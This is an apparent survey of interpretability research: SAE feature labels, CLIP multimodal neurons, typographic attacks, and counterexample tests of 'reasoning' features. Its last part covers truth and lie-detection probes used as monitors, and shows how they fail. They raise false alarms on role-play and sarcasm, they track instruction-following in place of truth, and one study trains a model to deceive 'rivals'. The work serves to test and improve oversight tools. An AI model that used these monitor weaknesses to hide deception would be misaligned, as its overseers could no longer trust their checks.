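These results come from an old model and early automatic labels, so they don't show how good current labels are. But the same flaw is worth checking for in any new scoring method. Paulo and colleagues avoid part of it by including more texts on which the feature doesn't fire. In their "detection" test, a model is given the label and predicts which of several texts make the feature fire. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the marked tokens within a text are the ones on which the feature fires. A label that names the right word but omits the context the feature needs can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both tests, like the one Tigges and colleagues used,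 are easy to pass if the texts on which the feature doesn't fire are unrelated to the label.

Some features have no good label of this kind. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Like the "John" neuron, it is much easier to label by its effect.

### Clear features that miss similar text

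A list of texts that activate a feature does not show where the feature should have fired but did not. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for these misses that needs no label, so a badly worded label cannot affect the result. They took the ten short texts that activate a feature most strongly and sampled five more, favoring strong activations. They gave all 15 to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. They then ran the new texts through the network and counted how many made the feature fire.

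They applied this to an SAE with a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 fired often enough and still fired when the examples were cut short. Most of these did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth, which the activating examples alone would not have shown.

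To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that had activated it. With 62 texts in one group and 24 in the other, this difference means little, and the imitations appear to have been good.

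Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is "absorption", in which a general feature, say for mathematics, doesn't fire because a narrower one, say for algebra, fires instead. A larger SAE can learn more narrow features, so absorption may partly explain the difference.

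Tian and colleagues measure whether a feature fires on texts like its own examples, which can be a much smaller set than its label suggests. Suppose a feature is labeled "harmful requests" but all its examples concern poisons. The language model will write more requests about poisons, the feature will fire, and its sensitivity will look excellent even if it doesn't fire on requests about bombs. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out rare features, and many of the things people want to monitor are rare.

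In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate features that follow meaning from features that follow wording. They argue that ordinary SAEs favour surface details because these SAEs must rebuild the activations at every token. Their "chunk-level" SAEs work on longer passages. One version, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over 32 to 512 tokens and learns to rebuild the average.

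To compare the two kinds, they took 1,000 random features from each SAE and examined ten texts, from different documents, that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. In the standard token-level SAE, 17.2 percent of features passed, compared with 34.8 percent for Mean-Chunk. This test is stricter than the usual reading of top examples because the judge must also check whether a surface rule explains the texts. It still covers only strong activations, and a feature that tracks a correlate subtler than a phrase or a punctuation mark would pass.

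In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues searched each SAE for a feature that picked out backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. Backtracking often comes with words like "wait", so they rewrote test passages to remove such words while keeping the change of plan. The chosen Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 percent of the passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5 percent. One of those two SAEs had done best on the original passages, averaged over five kinds of reasoning, so performance on ordinary text did not predict this failure. The researchers also ran the reverse check, keeping the cue words and removing the reasoning, which resembles the token-injection tests that others have used on SAE features. Mean-Chunk has a built-in advantage on both checks because averaging over a passage dilutes the effect of any one word. Its feature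 could still be responding to some other property of passages in which plans change.

### The same thing as a photograph, a drawing and a word

Removing one cue at a time works only for cues that someone has thought of. A cross-form test removes many cues at once by presenting the same thing in forms that look nothing alike. The test became well known through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match internet images with their captions and released in 2021.

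*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP that fires on photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and images of the word "spider". A neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The paper compares the CLIP neuron to a human neuron, reported in 2005, that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

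A photograph, a drawing and a printed word share hardly any colours, textures or outlines, so a response to all three rules out most simple visual correlates, but not associations. The Spider-Man neuron also fires on real spiders, a Barack Obama neuron fires more weakly on Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fires on breakfast. A neuron for rail transport in general could respond to a photograph of a tram, a sketch of one and the word "tram" without standing for trams specifically. Goh and colleagues prefer to think of these neurons as tracking topics, and warn that the name "concept neurons" can lead people to read too much into them. Some neurons may even group things by spelling, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

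The team sorted about 650 images by hand to test how well a label fit a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. Over 90 percent of the images that excited the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him, which measures its specificity at the top of its range. The team also searched the web for photographs of particular people giving speeches and compared the activations. Photographs of Trump produced the highest activations, and those of colleagues such as Mike Pence produced lower ones. Choosing images by who is in them, instead of by how strongly the neuron fires, makes it possible to find images of Trump that the neuron misses.

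The label for another neuron depends on which activation strengths are examined. The neuron fired most strongly on flags, country names and other national symbols of East Africa. At medium strength, which is far more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. A label based only on the strongest examples would have named a place and missed the more common response to ethnicity.

Failing to find a neuron for a concept also does little to show that the network hasn't learned it. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but its researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was encoded as a direction in activation space or in some more complicated arrangement.

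The response to written names was a weakness. When Goh and colleagues printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, the model's top answer became pizza, at 84 percent probability. Writing "trash" over photographs made the model classify 95 percent of them as waste containers, and writing "$$$" made it classify 36 percent as piggy banks. The text changed only about 7 or 8 percent of the pixels.

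Whether the neurons were wrong to fire on the word "pizza" depends on what they are taken to represent. Firing on the word is correct if a neuron represents the topic of pizza, but a mistake if it represents a pizza being in the picture. The cross-form test counts firing on the word as a success, so passing it cannot show that a unit detects objects. The classifier gave the wrong answer because it treated the activation as evidence of an object.

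The problem is smaller in the strongest systems but has not disappeared. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, photographed hundreds of kinds of objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, and had models choose between the object and the word. In control images, they painted over the writing but left the note. An early CLIP model scored 97.8 percent on the control images and 36.6 percent with the writing visible, which is worse than guessing. Across 99 models of this general type, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. Among chat models that accept images, several of the smaller ones lost between 39 and 59 points. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded, lost less, with GPT-4o falling from 99.5 to 96.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3 to 91.1 percent.

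CLIP, at least, still represents the object in a photograph when the wrong name is printed on it. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used such photographs to train probes on each layer of several CLIP models, some to identify the object and others the printed word. Accuracy for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99 percent at the end. A few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, carried most of the information about the text into the summary that the model uses to classify the image. In the smallest model, the researchers stopped 6 of the 144 heads from contributing to that summary. The model's accuracy on the mislabelled photographs rose from 46.9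 to 66.5 percent, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall.

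## Counterexamples written to break a feature's label

Printing "pizza" over a photograph of a chihuahua shows the word without the thing it names, which ordinary photographs seldom do. Wang and colleagues give a similar pair of sentences for backtracking. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes a change of plan without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but describes no change of plan. A feature that tracks backtracking should fire only on the first sentence, and a feature that tracks the word "wait" should fire only on the second.

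Ordinary text contains too few passages where a concept appears without its usual word, or the word without the concept, to show which of the two a feature detects. Suppose that out of 1,000 passages, 490 contain both backtracking and the word "wait", 490 contain neither, 10 contain only backtracking and 10 contain only the word. A feature that detects the word then agrees with the label "backtracking" on 980 passages, or 98 percent. A researcher could easily attribute the other 2 percent to labelling errors. If the researcher instead writes 250 passages for each of the four combinations, agreement falls to 50 percent.

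Passages that contain the cue but not the referent test whether the cue alone activates the feature, and passages that contain the referent but not the cue test whether the feature needs the cue. Researchers also test trained probes with rewritten inputs. The most detailed work on SAE features concerns reasoning.

### Three criteria and 100 candidates

Several groups have reported SAE features that stand for reasoning. Many of them compared a model's activations on written-out reasoning with its activations on other text, and picked the features that differed most. But written-out reasoning also has a recognisable style, full of phrases like "let's break this down". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two such features track in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

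1. It fires reliably on reasoning about many subjects, and much less on other text.
2. It does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. It keeps firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic.

Reasoning here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 excerpts of written-out reasoning and 1,000 excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt and ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size:

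d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) ÷ standard deviation

The team took the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. They repeated this for each of seven combinations of model and layer on two collections of reasoning, one mathematical and one general, giving 14 main configurations. Another eight configurations, with more models and other ways of ranking, bring the total to 22.

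The candidates were not very good detectors of reasoning to begin with. In one configuration, the team ranked features by how often a random reasoning excerpt activates them more than a random excerpt from the Pile. The top 100 averaged 67 percent, where chance would give 50. The two collections of reasoning text also produced quite different candidates. For the six Gemma 3 combinations, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features, although a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both.

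The short excerpts may have contributed to this. The team cut each one to 64 tokens, about 50 words, and people and models often use their first 50 words to announce a plan. Comparing such openings with general text will tend to select features for announcing plans, even if the SAE also has better features for reasoning.

### Injecting tokens

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues added the cue to text that contains no reasoning. For each candidate feature, they listed the tokens and short phrases that activated it most on the reasoning excerpts. They then inserted a few of these into 500 excerpts from the Pile and compared the activations with those on 500 unaltered excerpts. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or using whole phrases, and classified each feature by the largest effect.

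In the main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of candidates responded to the injected tokens. (The extra configurations widen the range to between 43 and 96 percent.) These figures include small effects. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives 1,400 candidates, some of them counted under both collections:

| Largest effect of injection (d) | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
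| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible (under 0.2) | 364 | 26% |

The large effects are good evidence that a few tokens can drive a feature, but the small ones are much weaker evidence. A network has to infer what kind of passage it is processing from incomplete text, and "therefore" is a reasonable sign of reasoning. A feature that represented the network's estimate of whether reasoning is under way might rise a little when the word appears.

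For one configuration, the team also compared activation sizes. Injection raised the average from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 for real reasoning. A few very active features probably account for much of the average, so for a typical feature, injected tokens may reproduce less of the effect of reasoning text.

The design also has a gap, because candidates that responded to tokens did not go on to the next test, which included reasoning without the cue. Some of them might have fired on that reasoning as well. Ma and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out features that respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning.

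### Counterexamples generated by a language model

The 364 candidates with negligible effects could still be tracking something subtler than individual tokens, such as a sentence pattern. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 per configuration, 248 in all, with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. The procedure for each feature was as follows:

1. Gemini saw the tokens and excerpts that activated the feature most and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects.
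2. It wrote five passages that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning. A passage counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning excerpts.
3. It wrote five paraphrases of the reasoning excerpts that activated the feature most, keeping the meaning and changing the wording. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum.
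4. The process repeated for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once there were at least three false positives and three false negatives.
5. Gemini reviewed the evidence and classified the feature as genuine or as a "confound", meaning that it tracks something else.

None of the 248 features was classified as genuine, and Gemini had high confidence in 236 of the verdicts. The extra configurations produced no genuine features either.

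In the published examples, feature 4010 of an SAE for Gemma-3-4B fired strongly on simple arithmetic problems, including one about Lily, who has six stamps and loses one. The original solution repeatedly used the phrase "I need to". Gemini wrote a false positive that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and complains about crumbs and paper towels. It also wrote a false negative that solves the stamp problem in different words, such as "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." The feature fired on the table-wiping text but not on the reworded solution, so "announces a task in the first person" is a much better label for it than "reasoning".

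Other examples are less convincing. One false positive for feature 14872 begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". The speaker then looks for the recommended pressure and tries to work out which tyre is low. This is everyday practical reasoning and arguably counts as what the paper calls deliberative planning, so the feature may have fired correctly. Some false negatives seem to have lost any reasoning the original contained along with its wording. One for feature 491 is a single sentence, with no reasoning steps, stating that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users want.

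### Whether a sound feature would survive

A long enough search for counterexamples will find some for almost any detector. In the earlier tests with drawn curves, for example, a barely visible change to the curve could sharply change a curve neuron's activation. A fair test therefore needs to run the same ten rounds on a control, such as a feature that researchers already have strong reason to think tracks its referent. Ma and colleagues report no such control. They also don't report having people check whether the passages contained reasoning, although Gemini both wrote the passages and gave the final verdict.

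As a rough calculation, suppose a feature responds correctly to 90 percent of the passages that Gemini writes, so each passage has a 10 percent chance of being a valid counterexample. Gemini can write 50 passages of each kind in ten rounds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least three valid counterexamples of each kind is about 79 percent, so a feature that most researchers would be happy with would usually fail.

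But most features failed much sooner than that. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75 percent of them needed no more than two. In two rounds, with ten passages of each kind, the feature in the example would fail only about 0.5 percent of the time. Gemini would need to succeed with roughly four passages in ten for three-quarters of the features to fail that quickly. The attempts were not independent, since Gemini could improve its hypothesis between rounds. Even so, the speed suggests that most of these features have common failures, at least where Gemini judged the passages correctly. A control would help show how many of the failures come from misjudged passages.

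The false negatives may be a fault of the SAE, with the network itself still representing the reasoning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. In a TopK SAE, only the k features with the highest scores can be active on a given token. A paraphrase may barely change a feature's score but raise another feature's score enough to push the first out of the top k. In the paper's SAEs for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 made the SAE reconstruct activations more accurately, but the share of paraphrases on which rare features stayed active fell from 65 to 50 percent.

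This probably explains few of the false negatives that Gemini found. Features close to the cutoff dropped out in 94 percent of cases, but those furthest above it dropped out in only 0.6 percent. Gemini paraphrased the excerpts that activated each feature most, so the feature's score on them should have been well above any cutoff. One of the SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested also does not rank its features, and none of them passed either.

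### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect these results. They model an activation as having two parts. The first is the cue, which has size a and always lies along the same direction. The second is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It has typical size b and is spread evenly and randomly over m other directions. They also assume that the SAE has a feature for every direction, so it could represent both parts in full.

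It does not do so because of the penalty on activity. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best sparse description shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets to zero any that are smaller than that. The cue loses very little, since all of it is in one coefficient. The varied part is divided among m coefficients of typical size b/√m, which become smaller as m grows, while the cutoff stays the same. The theorem states that the share of the varied part's energy (its squared size) that survives is at most

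2φ(u) ÷ u, where u = λ√m ÷ 2b

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If λ is 0.2 times b, the cutoff is 0.1b, and the results are:

| Directions (m) | Typical coefficient | Upper bound on share kept | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10b | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05b | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A formula in the proof gives the exact shares, which are well below the bound. A cue of size b would keep 81 percent of its energy in both cases. A second theorem gives a similar result for TopK SAEs. If k stays fixed while the number of directions grows, the recovered share of the varied part shrinks towards zero.

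The mathematics is sound, but it assumes from the start that the cue has a single direction and that reasoning is spread over hundreds. If all reasoning shared one strong direction, the same calculation would predict that the SAE keeps it. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could miss widely spread reasoning, but it gives no evidence that reasoning in real networks is spread this way. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say that it does not fully describe how SAEs train.

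They also acknowledge that information about reasoning may be distributed over many features, in which case testing features one at a time would miss it. A small blog study, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, found a similar pattern for topics. It tested GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B on 241 sets of texts, each expressing the same content in different forms, such as a formula and a sentence. Features that fired selectively on one form seldom did so on another form of the same content, with an average overlap of 15 percent in GPT-2 and 18 percent in Gemma. Across all features together, however, activations were more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics. Recognising a topic is much easier than recognising reasoning, but the result shows that a group of features can track content even when its most selective features track form.

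### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case on the other side in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They studied a version of Llama 8B trained to reason using the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", that are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in reference solutions to the same problems. They then scored each SAE feature by how much of its activation fell near those words, penalizing features that activated near only one or two of them. From the 200 highest-scoring features, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

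Choosing features by cue words makes it likely that some of them track cue words, as Ma and colleagues point out. Galichin and colleagues have two further arguments that the features track reasoning, the first being that they appear only after training for reasoning. They trained an SAE on the base model, retrained it in stages on the reasoning model and on reasoning text, and looked for close matches to the 46 features. They found matches for none of the features in the base model, for 4 percent when the base model read reasoning text, and for 51 or 60 percent with both the reasoning model and reasoning text, depending on the order of the stages. The features therefore reflect something the model learned in that training. But the model learned both to reason at length and to write "wait" and "alternatively" far more often, and a feature for either would show the same pattern.

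The second argument is that steering with some of the features improves the model's answers. The best result was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3 to 66.7 percent, or from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems. That feature was one of ten selected from the 46. Nine of the ten were chosen because they had done best on another mathematics benchmark. Of all 46, only nine raised the score on that benchmark by half a point or more, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

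*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then keeps those that control the strategy best. Steering with them moved models from wrong lines of reasoning to right ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein) studies small Pythia models on school mathematics problems. It swaps features from a run in which the model writes out its reasoning into a run in which it doesn't.

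Ma and colleagues ran a small steering test of their own, using the top three features from one SAE for Gemma-3-12B. On AIME, accuracy was 26.7 percent without steering and 26.7, 20.0 and 10.0 percent with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9 percent to 33.3, 20.2 and 13.6 percent. They describe these results as minimal changes or degradations, which understates the larger drops. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25 percent, so the strongest steering probably damaged the model's ability to give a valid answer. Neither these failures nor Galichin's gains establish what the features represent, because a feature can affect what a model writes without tracking what its label describes. For example, a feature that only makes the word "wait" more likely might still lead a model to check its work.

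The two groups came closest to testing the same features in Galichin's own SAE, which Ma and colleagues included among theirs. In that SAE, 77 percent of candidates from the mathematical collection and 59 percent from the general one responded to injected tokens, and none of the 40 features that Gemini examined passed. But Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by effect size, so these may not include any of Galichin's 46. Running both tests on those 46 would check the claim more directly.

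Wang and colleagues come closest to a reply. They accept the criticism of token-level SAEs and try to build better SAEs. One of their features detected backtracking without cue words 66 percent of the time, which suggests that a single feature can follow at least one kind of reasoning through a change of wording. Their results across five kinds of reasoning, including planning and induction, are more modest. For each kind, they average how often the chosen feature detects the reasoning without the cue words and how often it does not fire on the cue words alone. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6 and 25.9 percent. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, a design that reconstructs a passage's average activations and also predicts those of the neighbouring passage, scored between 59 and 64 percent. A feature that never fired would score 50 percent, so even the improved features are still far from tracking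 reasoning reliably.

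## Trained detectors for truth, lying and awareness of being tested

A probe learns whatever best predicts its training labels, whether or not that is the property people had in mind. This is a serious problem for the probes that developers would most like to use as monitors, which are trained to detect whether a statement is true, whether a model is lying, or whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. Labelled examples are easy to collect in each case, but it is hard to stop other properties from matching the labels. The lies in a training set usually come with an instruction to lie, and test questions usually have a recognizable style.

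### Two properties that never come apart in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows the problem in a simple game. A system prompt gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers in letters, using a new code for 0 and 1 in each conversation, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

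The flag's true value and the answer the game calls for can combine in four ways:

| | The game calls for "1" | The game calls for "0" |
|---|---|---|
| The flag is 1 | An ally asks | A rival asks |
| The flag is 0 | A rival asks | An ally asks |

Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, in which the model is honest. These conversations fill two of the four cells, and in both the true value and the called-for answer are the same. A probe for the true value and a probe for the called-for answer would therefore have identical training labels and end up with identical weights, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". This aliasing leaves open what the probe will do in conversations with rivals, where the two properties are opposites.

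Most probe studies report a score called AUROC (or AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, here a conversation in which the flag is 1, gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards scores 0. With rivals, every positive example for the true value is a negative example for the called-for answer, so

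AUROC for the called-for answer = 1 − AUROC for the true value

Jayabahu used rewards to train the language model Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals a false answer in every test conversation. At the final layer, truth probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. By the equation above, the same probes score 0.994 as detectors of the answer each conversation called for. New probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true value on the same activations, so the score of 0.006 does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

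The new probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Still, more conversations with allies could not have separated the two properties. A more important limit is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the new probes may just read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, probes trained on both kinds of user did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that they read something the network had computed. However, none of the models reliably lied to rivals in that version.

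Filling in the missing cells shows which of these two properties a probe tracks, but doesn't rule out another property that happens to match the labels in all four cells.

A perfect score on familiar data also doesn't show that a probe tracks what it is meant to track. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals and, for one of them, compared two probes trained on conversations with allies, one under that same instruction and the other under a different one. Both probes classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

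When a probe fails on a new kind of input, training another probe on that kind of input can help show whether the problem is in the original probe or in the network. If the new probe works, the network had usable information that the old probe missed. If the new probe also fails, the network may lack the information, or may store it in a part of the network the probe doesn't cover or in a form the probe can't detect.

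### Truth and unfamiliar wording

Truth probes usually learn from short factual statements that people have labelled true or false. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks still separate true statements from false ones when the wording is less like their training text. They tested ten models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, on four sets of statements. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish.

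They measured how unusual each statement was for a model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing the earlier ones. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For one family of models with public training data, the team confirmed that statements with higher perplexity contained word sequences rarer in that data.

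The study tested three ways of separating true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a small neural network used as a probe, and asking the model whether the statement was true and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. On the simplest statements, before any changes, all three scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as perplexity rose, and asking the model got worse fastest. The scores also fell on the other three datasets. Among the models, the decline was steepest for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and very slight for Gemma-3 4B. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly as on the full set.

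Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered dataset, so they attribute the decline to the networks rather than the probes. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes often fail on negated versions of their training statements. But when Haller and colleagues trained the small neural-network probe on negated statements, it did as well as on the originals, so those earlier failures probably came from the probes.

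The evidence against the networks is weaker than the evidence against those earlier probes. Both kinds of probe read only the last token of each statement, and reordering words or adding punctuation can change that token. The network might still hold the information at another position. The choice of token can't be the whole explanation, because the models' own answers also got worse, but heavy typos can make a statement hard for anyone to understand. Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the lower scores either, because translation lowered them more than other changes that raised perplexity about as little.

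Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also object to reading only the last token. They argue that most truth probes rest on two other doubtful assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, and that people's labels match what the model has learned. A model trained on no text about the city of Bissau may have no information about whether it is in Congo. The usual datasets still label the statement "Bissau is in Congo" as false, and a two-way probe can only classify it as true or false.

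The researchers tested 16 models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each dataset contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The city dataset had 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 about invented places. The researchers added an option to abstain in uncertain cases to three existing true-or-false probes, but the probes still confidently classified many statements about invented things as true or false. The probes also performed worse on subjects they had not been trained on.

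Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL, searches the whole statement for informative tokens. It trains one classifier to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements and a third for invented ones, then combines the three. It was more accurate than the two-way probes on familiar subjects and generalized better to new ones. They conclude that the networks have a third kind of signal, for statements they represent as neither true nor false, and that they do not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites.

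The same objection applies to both conclusions. The invented statements all contain made-up names, so a classifier could recognise these statements by the odd spelling of the names without detecting that the model lacks knowledge. Statements about real but obscure places would make a better test, though researchers would need to establish which places the model has never seen.

The made-up names also affect the comparison between the "true" and "false" directions. Suppose that truth and falsehood really are exact opposites, with true statements centred on t, false ones on −t, and invented ones on n, at right angles to t. With equal numbers of each, one could find a direction for each label by subtracting the average of the other two groups:

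- true: t − (−t + n)/2 = 1.5t − 0.5n
- false: −t − (t + n)/2 = −1.5t − 0.5n

Both directions contain −0.5n, because both classifiers have to exclude the invented statements. If n is three times as long as t, the two directions are at right angles. The method in the paper is more complicated, but it also trains each classifier against a mixture of the other groups. The finding that the "true" and "false" directions are not opposites is therefore weak evidence about how networks represent truth.

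### Lying, acting and disobeying

A false statement is not always a lie, so probes for lying need different training data from probes for truth. One widely used design, published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, places the same true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. It reads all but the last few tokens of the statement, so that it learns to detect the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement is true. The group trained another probe on role-play in which characters with a reason to lie either lied or told the truth.

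In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested both probes on situations in which Llama 3.3 70B says false or misleading things without trying to fool anyone. In one, the model plays an actor rehearsing the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it is sarcastic or plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only". Both probes raised false alarms on 87 to 100 percent of these responses. When the model answered as a 14th-century farmer, the role-play probe raised false alarms on 96 percent of responses and the instruction probe on 4 percent.

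The probes gave fewer false alarms (below 36 percent) when the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or spoke as a visiting alien. These tests may have been easier. In the published examples, the model adds honest comments such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response", and Gupta and colleagues included these comments when they averaged the probe's score over the whole response. The alien in their example correctly says that Russia is the largest country, so it said nothing false. The high false-alarm rates for sarcasm and recitation still show that neither probe is specific to the intention to deceive.

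Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to find out what such probes track, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who would get the answer wrong, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. After checking by hand, they had 8,916 responses. They count a character's false answer as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model reliably gives as an assistant.

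In this dataset the system prompt gives the answer away, because every false response follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The team therefore made a second version, with both responses placed after the character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth comes apart from one of its usual correlates:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
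- **A character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The model has to give the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, "[11]".

The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 means that the probe ranked every true answer above every false one.

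| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
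| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first five rows show earlier probes or adaptations of them, all of which did reasonably well on the original prompts. Two fell below chance when true and false answers followed the same prompt. On the compliance test, all five tended to rate the correctly formatted wrong answer as more truthful than the wrongly formatted right one. A model trained to be honest is usually also following instructions when it tells the truth, so truth-telling and compliance seldom occur separately in training data.

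The last row shows the team's own probe. The team trained it on simple true and false statements, as with some earlier probes, and on questions that the system prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. The training data included both possible answers to each of these questions, labelled as correct or incorrect. These answers filled the missing cells, which were true answers that disobey an instruction and false answers that follow one.

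Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three special tests are not very surprising, since they designed the training data to separate truth from these correlates. The score of 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. It also suggests that most of the failures in the table were due to the earlier probes rather than the network, since a linear probe could recover the right answer from the same network. The researchers do not think they have found every correlate. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so it must have been tracking some other correlate.

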